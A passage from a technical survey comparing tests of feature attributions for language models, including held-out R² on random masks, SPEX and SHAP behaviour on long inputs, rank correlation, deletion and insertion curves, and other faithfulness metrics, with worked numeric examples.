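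The results for the two longest groups are also harder to interpret, because DistilBERT can process at most 512 tokens at once and Kang and colleagues don't explain in their description of the experiment how they handled longer reviews. If they cut off the text at the limit, as is usual, at least half the words in the longest group had almost no chance of affecting f, and the effective number of features stopped growing at around 500. That would fit the small changes across the last three groups, but those changes could have other causes.

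Truncating the text could also create interactions between words. A long word may take up three tokens and its placeholder only one, so masking enough long words would bring later words within the limit. A word just past the cut-off would then affect the output under some masks and not others, for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

### Why SPEX's score falls further

On the shortest reviews, SPEX removes all of the error that Banzhaf values leave, to two decimal places. It removes 78% of that error at 32–63 words and only 29% on the longest reviews. Its lead shrinks because it recovers fewer of the interactions, which still account for about 40% of the variance on the longest reviews.

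The mask budget is the most likely reason the score changes with input length. At a fixed b, the number of masks SPEX uses grows only logarithmically with n, from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to 43,008 for the longest. The table compares this budget with the n log₂ n rule that Butler and colleagues later adopted.

| Features | Masks at b = 8 | Masks per feature | Masks divided by n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
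| 16 | 21,504 | 1,344 | 336 |
| 64 | 27,648 | 432 | 72 |
| 256 | 35,328 | 138 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 43,008 | 42 | 4.2 |

SPEX assumes that long inputs have no more important coefficients than short ones. Slow growth is harmless if that holds, but it becomes a problem if the effects spread over more words as inputs get longer.

Before SPEX has identified any coefficients, each of its 256 bins typically holds about 1/256 of the variance of f, or 0.4%. SPEX can decode a coefficient only if it stands out against the rest of its bin. If the coefficient's square is well below 0.4% of the variance, the other coefficients will flip the sign in too many of the readings. In a 1,000-word review where single words account for 60% of the variance in equal parts, each word accounts for 0.06%. By this rough calculation, SPEX would find none of them at first, although a plain regression would estimate them all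 quite well.

In real reviews, a few words affect the model's output strongly and many affect it weakly. SPEX finds the strong words and combinations, subtracts their effects, and can then detect somewhat weaker ones. On the longest reviews, it found 82 coefficients that together explain 71% of the variance, an average of about 0.9% each. For reviews of 128 words or more, it kept fewer coefficients than the review had words, so its surrogate must be missing many single words.

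Raising b by one doubles the number of bins, which halves the smallest coefficient that SPEX can detect but also doubles the number of model runs. If the budget limits SPEX's score, more masks should raise it, and there is good evidence that they do. When Butler and colleagues studied the hierarchy of interactions, they ran SPEX on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words until its R² exceeded 0.9. Kang and colleagues had reported 0.76 at the main setting, using the same DistilBERT model and reviews of almost the same length. SPEX's lead of 0.14 over LIME would have been closer to 0.3 at the higher score.

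The two declines in the table have different causes. LIME's score falls because of the function it has to predict, and no number of model runs can prevent that. Much of SPEX's decline comes from keeping b at 8, and more model runs can avoid that part, at least for inputs of up to 500 words.

The budget also makes it unclear whether the falling number of coefficients means that longer reviews have sparser functions. Nor is it good evidence of sparsity that the share of possible coefficients SPEX found to be non-zero drops to about 10⁻³⁰² on the longest reviews. There are 2ⁿ possible coefficients, so that share would be tiny for any surrogate that fits in a computer's memory.

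### Random masks of long inputs all keep about half

The test also changes with length, because the share of features that uniform masks keep varies less in longer inputs. Its standard deviation is 0.5/√n, which is 12.5 percentage points for 16 features, 3.1 for 256 and 1.6 for 1,000. Among 10,000 random masks of a 16-word sentence, about 21 would keep at least 14 words. Among the same number of masks of a 1,000-word review, the mask that keeps the most words would typically keep about 56% of them.

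The score covers texts ranging from nearly empty to nearly complete when the input is short, but only half-erased texts when the input is long.

How much this matters depends on the model. Suppose a model's answer depends on only three sentences. Random masks keep each of the three with probability 1/2 however long the input is, so all eight combinations remain equally common. Adding a hundred irrelevant sentences changes neither the variance of f nor the highest score an additive surrogate can reach. The HotpotQA scores don't quite fit this pattern, even though Kang and colleagues state that every question is answerable from at most three sentences. The other sentences must therefore affect the model's output, or the questions with long contexts must differ in other ways.

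Concentration matters much more when the output depends slightly on every feature. Suppose f is the tenth power of the share of features kept. The output is 1 for the full text, 0.35 with 90% of it and 0.001 with half of it, which could describe a model whose output drops sharply when some of the text is missing. With 16 features, the best additive surrogate scores only 0.30, because the masks cover a wide stretch of a steep curve. With 1,000 features, it scores 0.96, because the masks cover a stretch of the same curve short enough for a straight line to fit well.

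The surrogate that scores 0.96 predicts an output of about 0.01 for the full text, where the true output is 1. It is accurate on half-erased texts but useless for explaining the original. The score has thus risen threefold without the explanation of the original text getting any better. A similar effect may have contributed to the higher scores of marginal attributions on longer HotpotQA and DROP inputs, but scores at a single keep rate are not enough to tell.

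### Why SHAP's score collapses

Concentration helps explain the worst numbers in the table. An extreme example shows how badly Shapley values can predict the output for half-erased inputs.

Suppose f is 1 only when all n features are kept, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/n, and the surrogate's constant is f(none kept) = 0. The surrogate therefore predicts the share of features kept. With three features, it predicts 1/3 on the three masks that keep one feature and 2/3 on the three that keep two, while f is 0 on all six. The squared errors sum to 3 × 1/9 + 3 × 4/9 = 5/3. The total squared deviation of f from its mean of 1/8 is only 7/8, so

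R² = 1 − (5/3)/(7/8) ≈ −0.90

For general n, the surrogate's mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/(4n) − 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 1/4 as n grows. The variance of f is 2⁻ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which roughly halves with each added feature. The score is therefore about −280 with ten features, as in the earlier example of ten interchangeable sentences, and about −275,000 with 20. By contrast, the score of the best additive surrogate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks towards zero.

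A real model is unlikely to depend on every word of a long review in this way, but Shapley surrogates can also fail on functions that are almost perfectly additive under random masks. Suppose f is the square of the share of features kept. Each feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values are again both 1/n. The best additive surrogate uses these scores and reaches an R² of 0.97 with 16 features and over 0.999 with 1,000. The Shapley surrogate uses the same scores but has a constant of 0, so it predicts about 0.5 for a half-erased input when the true output is about 0.25. Its R² is −2.4 with 16 features and about −248 with 1,000.

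The whole failure comes from the constant. The mean squared error of any surrogate is the variance of its errors plus the square of its average error, so

R² = (R² after correcting the constant) − (average error)² / (variance of f)

Shapley values must add up to f(all kept) − f(none kept), so the prediction for a half-erased input lies about midway between f(none kept) and f(all kept). If the model's output for such inputs is different, the gap stays roughly the same as the input length n grows. But the variance of f shrinks, because the masks become more alike and each word has less influence, so the penalty tends to grow in proportion to n.

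If the constant were the only source of error, an average error of only about four standard deviations of f would be enough to give SHAP's average of −17.31 on the longest reviews. It may not be the only source, because SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of masks, which adds random error. The drop from −4.78 to −17.31 between the last two groups may well come from a single review. DROP scores −5.29 in one group but close to zero in the groups on either side.

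To compare Shapley values fairly with other scores on long inputs, researchers can replace the constant with one fitted on random masks, which takes very few extra runs. The fitted constant would remove the entire penalty in the example with the square, but with ten features the score in the all-features example would still be far below zero.

### Why adding interactions can make the collapse worse

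On reviews of 16 to 31 words, the Shapley-Taylor index averaged −710.85 with terms up to order three but scored 0.46 with pairs only. Third-order terms worked well on shorter reviews, where the index scored 0.81.

The reason may be how the index calculates its lower-order terms. When the index includes third-order terms, the score of every pair depends on the model's output when all other words are replaced by placeholders. A review of 31 words has 465 pairs. If their scores are too high by 0.1 on average, their sum is too high by about 46 when all the words are present. The triples have to cancel this excess, because all the scores must add up to the right total for the full input.

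When half the input is erased, the two errors no longer cancel. A random mask keeps both members of a pair a quarter of the time and all three members of a triple an eighth of the time. The pairs then contribute about +12 and the triples about −6, which leaves an error of nearly 6 in a logit that may vary by only 1 or 2. Sampling error in the estimates for thousands of triples would add to this error.

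Faith-Shap shows a similar weakness on HotpotQA. On inputs of 8–15 sentences, it averaged −19.14 with pairs, −2.33 with triples and 0.73 with sets of four, while SHAP averaged −1.09. Faith-Banzhaf has the same terms but didn't show this weakness on the same questions, so the difference presumably comes from Faith-Shap's weights and from estimation error. Kang and colleagues couldn't get the Shapley-Taylor index to finish within thirty minutes on HotpotQA or DROP.

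### How many model runs a long input needs

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX because running a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes too much compute. They compared it with SPEX and LASSO using α · n log₂ n masks, with α = 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their inputs were film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 features.

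ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than the marginal approach on average over the four datasets. The gap widened with α because LASSO levelled off at the limit for additive surrogates. The evidence that ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many model runs as SPEX comes from the reviews and the captioned images. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the larger CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be greater for models that take longer to run.

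SPEX matched LASSO only at the larger budgets in these tests. This seems to conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, who found that SPEX beat every marginal method on long inputs and was often ahead even at b = 4, with a sixteenth of the masks. Two differences between the experiments may explain most of the discrepancy. For an input with 64 sentences, the largest budget in *ProxySPEX* is 3,072 masks, a ninth of SPEX's main setting. LASSO also performs better than the ridge regression behind the Banzhaf values when masks are scarce and few features matter.

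The two papers' HotpotQA and DROP scores are also hard to compare by budget, because the main text and appendix of *ProxySPEX* name different Llama models.

ProxySPEX's results reveal little about the effect of length, because each dataset covers a single narrow range. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to a far larger problem, in which the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They reused 300,000 training runs from Ilyas and colleagues' work, which corresponds to an α of only about 0.38. They judged the result by inspecting the interactions found for 60 test images. Many look sensible, such as groups of near-identical pictures, but without an R² we can't tell how much of the variation these interactions explain.

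### Comparing scores across lengths

A comparison between short and long inputs is easiest to interpret when both come from the same text. A review of 1,024 words can be divided into blocks of 64, 16, 4 or 1 words, which gives 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 features. The model, the wording and the original output stay the same, so differences between reviews can't affect the comparison. The scores will still differ, because the attribution for a larger block includes the interactions between more words.

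Every mask over blocks is also a mask over words, so an analyst can fit one surrogate to single words and test it on both kinds of mask. The text and the attribution are the same in both tests, so neither can explain a change in score. The analyst can also allow only 16, 64 or 256 words of the review to be removed and keep the rest in every run. This also tests the surrogate on inputs much closer to the full review.

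The budget, or number of masks, also needs to be chosen carefully. Between 64 and 1,024 features, SPEX's budget at a fixed b grows by a factor of 1.6, while a budget of n log₂ n grows by a factor of 27. Two teams using these two rules could find opposite effects of length with the same method and model. The best remedy is to double the number of masks until the score stops rising, and to report the whole curve. When this takes too much compute for a long input, researchers should at least state whether the score was still rising at the last doubling.

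Scoring an attribution at several keep rates, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, shows whether it also predicts outputs well when inputs are not half-erased. For long inputs, each rate covers only a narrow range in the share of features kept. With 1,000 features and a keep rate of 0.9, that share averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

The analyst should calculate R² separately for each rate, because pooling the rates would mostly reward a surrogate for predicting higher outputs when more text remains. Suppose f is additive over 1,000 words whose effects have a standard deviation equal to their mean. An attribution that gives every word the same score would get an R² of about 0.99 on masks pooled from the three rates, but only 0.5 at each rate alone.

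*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a similar problem in two other faithfulness scores, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, where the attribution affects how many words stay in the text. A method that assigns higher attribution values on average may keep more words, which inflates its result even if it ranks the words no better. R² on random masks avoids this particular fault because the attribution doesn't affect which features are removed, but only if every method is tested on the same masks at the same keep rate.

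## Other tests of attributions and when they disagree with this one

Held-out R² is one of many tests of an attribution, and which method scores best often depends on the test. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. This is partly because the tests measure different things.

In another invented example, a model answers a question from three sentences, A, B and C. A and B state the same fact, so the model's output f rises by 4 if at least one of them is present. C adds 1 independently. f is therefore 5 for the full input and 0 for the empty one. The table scores four attributions of this model. "Single removals" assigns each sentence the drop in f when only that sentence is removed, which is 0 for A because B still supplies the fact.

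| Attribution | Scores for A, B, C | R² | Rank correlation | Fall in f, top sentence removed | Fall in f, top two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | 2, 2, 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2, 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0 | 4 |
| Single removals | 0, 0, 1 | −0.23 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate with a pair term | 4, 4, 1, and −4 for A with B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |

The single removals have the worst R² but beat the Banzhaf values when one sentence goes. When two go, the order reverses.

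### Rank correlation over random masks

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) uses random masks, as R² does, but compares only the order of the outputs:

LDS = ρ( f(m), a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ )

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. To compute the LDS, we rank the masks by the model's output and by the sum of the kept features' scores, then correlate the two rankings. The LDS measures how well the scores predict which of two ablations leaves the output higher.

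The LDS comes from work on training data. Ilyas and colleagues had used ordinary correlation, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the LDS, which compares ranks, in *TRAK* (2023). TRAK estimates the influence of training examples from gradients, and comparing ranks avoids having to fit a scale and a constant to TRAK's estimates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used the LDS to evaluate ContextCite, with sentences of the context in place of training examples.

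A drawback of the LDS is that it ignores offset and scale. In the two-word example, the best additive surrogate, the Shapley surrogate and the surrogate from single removals all have an LDS of 1/3, but their R² values are 1/3, −1/3 and −1.67. All three put the four masks in the same order, so no test based on order can distinguish them. For the same reason, the LDS may largely fail to detect SHAP's collapse on long reviews.

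The LDS can also hide interactions between features. In the earlier example, where f is the tenth power of the share of features kept, the best additive surrogate for 16 features has an R² of only 0.30 but an LDS of 1, because its predictions and the outputs both rise with every feature added. The surrogate correctly predicts which of two ablations lowers the output more, but it predicts the size of the drop poorly, and the LDS doesn't reflect this.

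Errors that barely affect R² can lower the LDS more. Suppose one sentence moves the output by 10 and twenty others move it by about 0.5 each. An attribution that scores the large sentence correctly and gives the others zero has an R² of 0.95. Its LDS is only about 0.87, because it predicts the same output for all masks that keep the large sentence, and likewise for all masks that remove it. An attribution with every score right but its constant off by 10 has an LDS of 1 and an R² of about −2.8.

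I expect most researchers to prefer R² for surrogates that predict f in its own units, and the LDS for attention weights and gradients.

### Removing the highest-scoring features

A simpler test removes the features that the attribution ranks highest and measures how far the output moves. For language models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the *top-k log-probability drop*:

drop(k) = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k sentences)

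A larger drop counts as better. Kang and colleagues use a version called *top-r removal*, which suits surrogates with interactions. The surrogate picks the whole set S of r features whose joint removal it predicts will change the output most, and the score is

|f(all kept) − f(all except S)| / |f(all kept)|

Choosing the set jointly can give a different result from taking the top r sentences in a fixed ranking. In the three-sentence example, the best single removal is C, but the best pair is A and B. Because that pair leaves out C, no fixed ranking of the three sentences can be right for both r = 1 and r = 2. The surrogate with a pair term gets both right because it recalculates the best set for each r.

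Top-r removal tests inputs that uniform masks almost never produce. With 1,000 features, for example, removing the top ten keeps 99% of the input. This makes the test a useful companion to R² on long inputs. However, it uses only one model output for each r, so it doesn't check the scores of the other features. An attribution can do well if it gives one decisive sentence the top score and the rest random scores. Dividing by |f(all kept)| also makes the result unstable when f is a logit near zero.

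### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves repeat the removal test for every r. The *deletion* test removes features one at a time, from highest-scoring to lowest, and plots the output after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the output fell early. The *insertion* test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good. Many researchers know these tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a method for explaining image classifiers.

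The two curves can favour opposite rankings. With the area scaled so that a constant output of 5 would give 1, the three-sentence example works out like this:

| Order of the sentences | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| A, C, B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| C, A, B | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The order A, C, B is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. Adding one copy of the repeated fact and then C raises the output quickly, but lowering it quickly requires removing both copies. A researcher who reports only one of the curves in effect decides how an attribution should treat repetition.

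Recent work on language models still uses deletion tests. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) study models that reason in several steps, where the final answer depends on the model's own earlier sentences as well as on the prompt. Their method, CAGE, measures how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, then passes the credit back through those links to the prompt. They applied it to five existing attribution methods and tested the resulting scores by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-scoring first, and measuring the probability of the original output.

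CAGE improved the area in all 80 comparisons in Walker and Ewetz's main results, which cover Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average improvement was 11% on multi-step questions and a fact-listing task, and 16% on arithmetic problems. With Qwen 3 8B on the multi-step questions, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for a method that removes each sentence and records the drop in log-probability. These results are consistent evidence that CAGE produces better rankings, but they don't show that the scores predict the size of any change. The comparison also left out surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

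They also ran a test with a partly known answer. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the arithmetic problems, and counted an original sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. For Qwen 3 8B with CAGE, Integrated Gradients covered 58% of the original sentences and ReAGent, which replaces text with another model's guesses, covered 44%. ReAGent did better on deletion, where a smaller area is better, with 0.149 against 0.196 for Integrated Gradients. The coverage test assumes that a model should depend about equally on every original sentence, but it may depend very little on one of them. A faithful attribution would then give that sentence a small share, and the test would count it as not covered.

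### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues popularised a closely related pair of tests in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Both start from an extract R, usually the highest-scoring words. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much probability the predicted class loses without the extract, and *sufficiency* measures how much of it survives when only the extract remains. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, write them as

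comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without R))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(R alone))

They then rescale both by the result for an empty input and average over extracts of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

If the extract is the single highest-scoring sentence, in the three-sentence example it is A under the Banzhaf values (tied with B) and C under single removals. A alone preserves 4 of the output's 5 points and C alone preserves 1, so the Banzhaf values do better on sufficiency, as they do on R². Removing A changes nothing, while removing C lowers the output by 1 point, so the single removals do better on comprehensiveness.

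Zhao and Aletras object that both tests ignore the scores within the extract. Two attributions with "like" and "movie" as their top words get the same result, even if they rank the two words differently. Their *soft* versions keep every word but blank out part of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's score, and soft comprehensiveness removes it with that probability. These versions use all the scores, but Huang and Chan found that a method can improve its result by giving higher scores overall.

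To compare the tests, Zhao and Aletras measured *diagnosticity*, the share of cases in which a test prefers a real attribution to random scores for the same input. They used five attribution methods and four datasets, with BERT and similar models:

| Test | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions do better, but these numbers are low compared with the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since they count as failures and the max(0, …) in the formulas makes them more likely. The attributions, all based on attention or gradients, may also have been hardly better than random on these models. Diagnosticity can't distinguish a bad test from bad attributions, because it assumes that the real attribution is more faithful than the random one.

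### Measuring correct answers instead of probabilities

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, replace the probability with the share of questions that a model answers correctly. They divide by the gain from having the context at all:

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

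removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

The combined score is the square root of the product of utility and removal impact. Extracts like sentence A, which are sufficient but easy to replace, score high on utility and low on removal impact, so they get a low combined score.

For Llama 3 8B, the top-ranked method changed with k. TracLLM, which searches long contexts by removing parts of them, ranked first for k = 1 (0.61). AttriBoT, a fast approximation to single removals, ranked first for k = 2 (0.50), and ContextCite for k = 3 (0.56). These differences may be mostly noise. Every utility and removal impact for these three methods is a multiple of one-eighth, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that the context changed the outcome of only a few questions.

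Trinh and colleagues also raise a broader objection to tests based on removal, which include the LDS, top-k drops and held-out R². Suppose a passage correctly describes a function in an old version of a programming library, and the model learned the same fact in training. Removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores near zero even though it supports the answer. They argue that a faithful method should rank passages the same way before and after a model learns their content.

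That conclusion is hard to accept if an attribution is supposed to explain what an output depended on. A model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage, so removing the passage has a smaller effect and a correct attribution should change. An attribution that stayed the same would pass their consistency test but have a lower R². Their point still matters to anyone who uses attributions to choose citations, because a low score doesn't mean a passage is irrelevant.

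### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that is closer to R². When an ablation removes some features, their scores should add up to the fall in the output from its original value. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of this prediction:

infidelity = average over masks of ( Σ scores of removed features − [f(all kept) − f(m)] )²

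This version is for on-off masks, but the general definition allows any perturbation of the input, including small amounts of noise. The analyst chooses the distribution of perturbations, as with R².

The formula tests a surrogate that must be exactly right on the full input. With uniform masks, 1 − infidelity/variance of f is the R² of that surrogate. The constraint can change which attribution ranks higher. In the three-sentence example, the Banzhaf values have an infidelity of 2, while scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 reduce it to 1.25, the lowest possible for an additive attribution. But C always adds 1, whichever other sentences are present, so its score of 0.5 is wrong. The low score compensates for errors on A and B that the surrogate's constant could absorb if it were free to vary. With a free constant, as in the usual R², these scores reach 0.63 and the Banzhaf values reach 0.69.

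Infidelity is a reasonable choice when the goal is to predict how far the output will move from its original value. As with the interpretation error, one has to divide it by the variance of f before comparing models or inputs.

### Removing one feature at a time

Sometimes the user wants to know only what would happen without a particular document. No surrogate is needed for a single document, because one extra model run gives the answer. For all n features, it takes n runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, treat these n outputs as the target and ask how few runs can estimate them. The natural test is then the error on single removals:

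error = largest |estimated output without i − f(all except i)| over all features i

Their method gradually reduces the attention paid to each feature instead of switching the feature on or off. It measures how the output starts to change as attention to random combinations of features is reduced, including how the rate of change itself changes, and extrapolates to the point where one feature is fully off. The extrapolation works if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call *stability*.

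Under this condition, they prove that reaching an error proportional to ε takes on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations, however many features there are, and that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, ignoring an unknown constant factor, so the method helps only with long contexts. Each evaluation also takes longer than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals.

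In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B twelve passages and asked it about a coating that turns blue when heated, which only the seventh passage describes. They measured the effect of that passage directly and estimated the effects of the other eleven. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as the theory requires. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that twelve ordinary runs may be faster than their method.

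Exact single-removal effects can still mislead someone who wants to shorten a prompt. In the three-sentence example, removing A or B alone has no effect, but deleting both would reduce the output from 5 points to 1. The poor R² of −0.23 reflects this mistake, but the error on single removals doesn't, because it is zero.

### Tests with a known answer

None of these tests compares an attribution with the features the model is known to use. Researchers can make that comparison if they design the model to use particular features. Training a network on artificial data doesn't guarantee that it will use the intended ones. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the object in the centre of the image, one of the features it was supposed to learn. The researchers therefore set another network's weights by hand. This network recognises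 certain colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common colour, so every pixel of those colours matters equally.

One test scored attributions by how well the highlighted pixels matched the pixels that mattered. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when they used the true background colour to represent missing pixels, but failed when they used black, even though the background was nearly black. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

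They also used the network to check three common tests of attributions. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer and by their scores on each test, then correlated the rankings. They did this for the plain network and for a version altered to behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do on ablated inputs. One of the tests, *Sensitivity-n*, removes random sets of n features and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in the output.

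| Test | Agreement with the known answer, plain network | Same, with erratic behaviour on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Of the three tests, sensitivity-n is the most similar to held-out R², and it agreed best with the known answer under both conditions. This is some support for testing on random sets instead of following a ranking, but the evidence comes from small convolutional networks that count colours, and Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test R² itself. All three tests also became less reliable when the network reacted to unfamiliar inputs. Retraining the model on ablated inputs is one attempt to remove that effect.

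A more recent study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), plants the answer in the text. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features with few active at once.

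The next test used 100 pairs of original and edited sentences, in which the source of the change in sentiment was known. Some edits deleted the only sentiment word, and others added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. The test checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the changed features than to randomly chosen ones, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5.

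| Edit | SHAP | Classifier weights alone | GPT-2's preference moved the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment clause added | 0.792 | 0.610 | 70% of pairs |
| Sentiment word deleted | 0.520 | 0.503 | 77% of pairs |

The last column compares how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, to check that the edits worked. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads its effect over many features, each of which moves too little to detect. They conclude that attributions are better at detecting an influence that is present than one that is absent.

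The gap between 0.792 and 0.520 may have a more ordinary explanation, which is the size and position of the edits. Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features only at the last token of each sentence. A clause added at the end changes that token and brings several new words, while deleting a word in the middle affects the last token only indirectly. Testing edits that add a single word in the middle of a sentence would help settle this.

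Held-out R² would give a very different result for the same scores. The classifier is linear, so its features can't interact. If an ablation sets missing features to their average, SHAP predicts the classifier's output exactly and R² is 1. The attribution is perfectly faithful to the classifier but nearly useless for finding the effects of a deleted word. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed single features and compared the effect on GPT-2's own preference with SHAP's scores. The sizes agreed weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.256, and the directions didn't agree at all. SHAP explained the classifier, not GPT-2, so such results could mean that the classifier relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use in the same way.

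### Agreement with human labels

Kang and colleagues' comparison with human annotations used the sentence labels in HotpotQA. If H is the set of labelled sentences and S₁, …, Sᵣ are the r strongest interactions, their measure is

Recovery@r = (1/r) · Σ |Sᵢ ∩ H| / |Sᵢ|

An interaction counts as 1 if people labelled all its sentences, and as 0.5 if they labelled only one of its two sentences. Kang and colleagues used r = 10.

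Methods with interactions have a built-in advantage on this measure. If people labelled three sentences, a marginal attribution can list each of them only once among its top ten features, so it can't score above 0.3. A method with interactions can list the three sentences, their three pairs and the triple, which gives it seven full matches and a score of at least 0.7. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing interaction methods with one another than with marginal ones.

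Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, object that the labels form a flat set while SPEX produces interactions. Yu also helped develop SPEX, so this is partly self-criticism. They describe the labels as words. HotpotQA's labels mark whole sentences, but the objection still applies. If people labelled sentences 2 and 5, the pair {2, 5} gets full marks whether the model needed both sentences or could have used either one. Those are opposite interactions, but the labels don't distinguish them, so two models that combine the facts differently could get the same score.

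A better comparison would ask people about combinations of features. Sanchez and Yu recommend blind review by experts, with decoys mixed in. They cite a heart disease study in which biologists judged gene interactions without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly and which were random or mid-ranked. For HotpotQA, annotators could judge whether two sentences are both needed or repeat each other. This would still measure plausibility, although a low score might be the first sign that a model had guessed the answer from a single sentence.

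### Choosing a test

The best test depends on what someone plans to do with the attribution.

| Question | Test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How well do the scores predict the output under many different removals? | held-out R² | uniform masks of long inputs all keep about half |
| Do the scores put removals in the right order? | LDS | ignores errors in offset and scale |
| Which r features change the output most when they go together? | top-r removal | results can reverse with r, so try several |
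| Is this extract enough to produce the answer? | sufficiency or insertion | doesn't show whether other text would do as well |
| Does the answer survive without this extract? | comprehensiveness or deletion | repeated facts make each copy look unimportant |
| How far will the output move from its original value? | infidelity | can distort the scores of features that don't interact |
| What happens without this one document? | remove it and run the model | effects of single removals don't add up |
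| Can the method find a cause known to be there? | hand-built networks or planted edits | the artificial case may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Do people regard the same text as evidence? | Recovery@r or blind review | measures plausibility, not faithfulness |

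## When a high score can mislead

A high R² on held-out masks shows that a surrogate predicts the model's output well when random parts of the input are missing. People usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as why the model answered the intact input as it did or what a different model would do. Those conclusions can be false even when the score is high.

### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

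Most models have seen little training text that resembles a review with a placeholder in every second position. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of such an ablation may reflect how the model extrapolates far from its training data, rather than the role of the removed feature.

R² can be high even when the attributions mostly describe the placeholder that replaces removed words, because the training and test masks damage the input in the same way. Suppose a review has 100 words, and each placeholder lowers the logit by 0.05. Removing any of four words of praise lowers it by a further 0.45. These effects add up, so an additive surrogate has an R² of 1. It gives the four words 0.5 each, or 2.0 in total, and the other 96 words 0.05 each, or 4.8 in total. The placeholder accounts for 5.0 of the combined 6.8.

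These scores are accurate about the effects of placeholders, but they mislead someone who wants to know which words made the intact review positive. One way to check for this is to refit only the surrogate's constant and test it on masks that use a different replacement, such as deletion. If deletion had no side effects in the example, R² would fall from 1 to 0.69. In practice deletion also has side effects, so a drop doesn't show which replacement caused it. But a score that stays high under two quite different replacements is good evidence that the attribution reflects the words rather than the replacement.

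The objection is weaker when the features are retrieved documents than when they are words, because removing two of five documents still leaves an ordinary prompt, while hiding half the words in a paragraph does not.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to avoid this problem. They replaced the pixels that an attribution ranked highest with an uninformative value in every training and test image. They then trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Unfamiliarity with altered images can't explain the fall, because the new network was trained on them.

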